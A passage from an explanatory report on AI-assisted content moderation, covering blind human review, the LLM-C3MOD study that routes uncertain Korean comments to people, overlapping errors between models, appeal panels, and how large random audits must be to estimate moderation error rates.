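Selection also affects complaints about posts that platforms left up. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases it reviewed about alleged hate speech that had stayed online. Many of these cases came from groups that search for such posts. In cases from one of these groups, the Slovak organisation digiQ, it disagreed 84% of the time. These results show that platforms left up a good deal of hate speech even after someone had reported it, but not what share of all reported posts, let alone all posts, they misjudged.

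### Ways to organise review

A platform can hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. This stops the model's verdict from influencing the reviewer, which happened when crowdworkers saw GPT-4's labels. Huang notes that if the two separate verdicts differ, the case is probably hard and can go to someone more senior.

Hiding the model's verdict takes more of the reviewer's time, because they must judge each case from scratch. A platform could instead hide it in only a random 5% of cases and compare how often reviewers disagree with the model there and in the rest. If they disagree in 12% of the hidden cases but change only 3% of the visible verdicts, the visible verdicts are probably influencing them. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with professional moderators. Where reviewers do need help, the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues gives some support for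 showing them arguments for several answers instead of a single recommendation.

*LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that sends only uncertain cases to people. The test used 171 Korean comments that required knowledge of Korean politics, history or internet culture. A language model first searched the web and wrote neutral notes on the cultural background. GPT-4o then judged each comment three times using the notes. If all three answers agreed, that decision was final. Otherwise, three graduate students from Indonesia and Germany read a translation of the comment with the same notes and decided by majority vote.

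| | Comments | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three matching model answers, no human review | 143 | 112 (78%) | 31 |
| Model answers differed, people decided | 28 | 21 (75%) | 7 |
| Whole system | 171 | 133 (78%) | 38 |

The system did better than GPT-4o alone, which was right 71% of the time. But 31 of the system's 38 errors were in cases that no person saw. In those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer three times, and the system treated the agreement as certainty.

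Most of the improvement also came on comments that people did not review. The system got 112 of these 143 comments right, while GPT-4o alone would have got about 103. On the 28 reviewed comments, people added only about two more correct answers. The cultural notes probably explain much of the improvement. In a small preliminary test on 12 comments, the notes raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 92% and people's from 22% to 61%, though the same people had already seen those comments once without notes.

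The human stage still helped with the 28 disputed comments. The human majority was right on 75% of them, while the three model runs were right on only 43%, 57% and 61%, even with the notes. It's encouraging that people who couldn't read Korean did this well, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

The study reports an 83.6% reduction in human work because people saw only 28 of the 171 comments. That figure is right if the alternative is three reviewers for every comment. Compared with one reviewer per comment, the system cuts the work roughly in half, from 171 judgments to 84 (three for each of the 28 comments).

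Three runs of one model repeat its mistakes, but mixing models from different companies did not make unanimous decisions more accurate in a separate comparison by Park and colleagues. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 agreed unanimously on 78% of comments and were right on 72% of those. Three copies of GPT-4o agreed on 84% and were right on 75% of those.

The mixed group would have sent about ten more comments to people and still left about 37 unanimous errors, compared with 36. Models from different companies evidently misread many of the same Korean references. This was one small test with models that are now old, and a second model may work better for other kinds of error. For example, it could reveal that an update had changed the main model's behaviour. But a platform should measure how much the two models' errors overlap before it counts their agreement as a check.

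A panel can discuss a difficult case, hear from the user and publish its reasons. It can also find that the rule itself is the problem, as the Oversight Board did with the "cowardly bot" comment. A reviewer who only checked whether the comment broke the rule would have upheld the removal.

Panels are slow, and they depend on someone identifying the hard cases. A model that selects the cases it is least certain about will miss its confident mistakes, so users should also be able to submit cases. Panels can publish their decisions for reviewers and models to use in later cases, though there is little evidence on how much this guidance improves later decisions.

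### How large must an audit be?

Random audits avoid the selection problem in appeals and routing, because every decision has a known chance of being checked. The auditor should judge each post without seeing the model's decision, and the sample must include posts the platform left up.

The required sample size depends on the error rate and the precision wanted. For a 95% confidence level, the usual formula is:

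n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error. To estimate a rate near 5% to within one percentage point:

n = 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

About 1,825 randomly chosen cases are therefore enough for one estimate. The number needed is almost the same for a million decisions as for a billion, so even a huge platform can get a single overall figure by reviewing relatively few cases.

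Separate estimates for each language and type of rule require far more cases. A platform with 50 languages and 10 categories of rules has 500 combinations, so it would need 500 × 1,825 = 912,500 cases. At a 95% confidence level, about 25 of the 500 estimates would still miss the true rate by more than the margin of error.

At five minutes per case, this audit would take about 76,000 hours, or 42 people working full time for a year. That is less than 1% of the moderation staff Meta reports for the EU alone. A small platform couldn't afford it, but it could accept a margin of two percentage points, which would cut the sample to a quarter, or audit the languages with the most complaints first. A separate estimate for each of the 24 official EU languages, not split by rule, would take 43,800 cases in total.

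Estimating the rate of missed violations takes far larger samples. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million posts, missed violations made up about 0.1% of the posts left up, so a margin of one percentage point would be useless. Estimating the rate to within 0.02 points, the same relative precision as before, takes about 96,000 cases for a single language and rule.

Auditors can reduce this number by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Suppose 200,000 of the posts left up had scores just below the removal threshold. The auditors could check 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the remaining 9.6 million, then weight each result by the size of its group. That would give a good estimate of the violations just below the threshold. But even if the auditors found no violations in the second sample, there could still be as many as 14,000 in that group. Violations with low scores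 would remain largely unmeasured, so the platform would also need user reports and people who search for violations in each language.

A larger sample also can't correct for the auditors' own mistakes. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, and auditors recognise 90% of those but also call 3% of the correct decisions wrong. They would report an error rate of about 7.4%, however many cases they checked. A platform can reduce this problem by having two auditors judge each case separately. It should publish their rate of disagreement with the error rate, because in categories where they often disagree, the "errors" may be the kind of hard case Huang describes.
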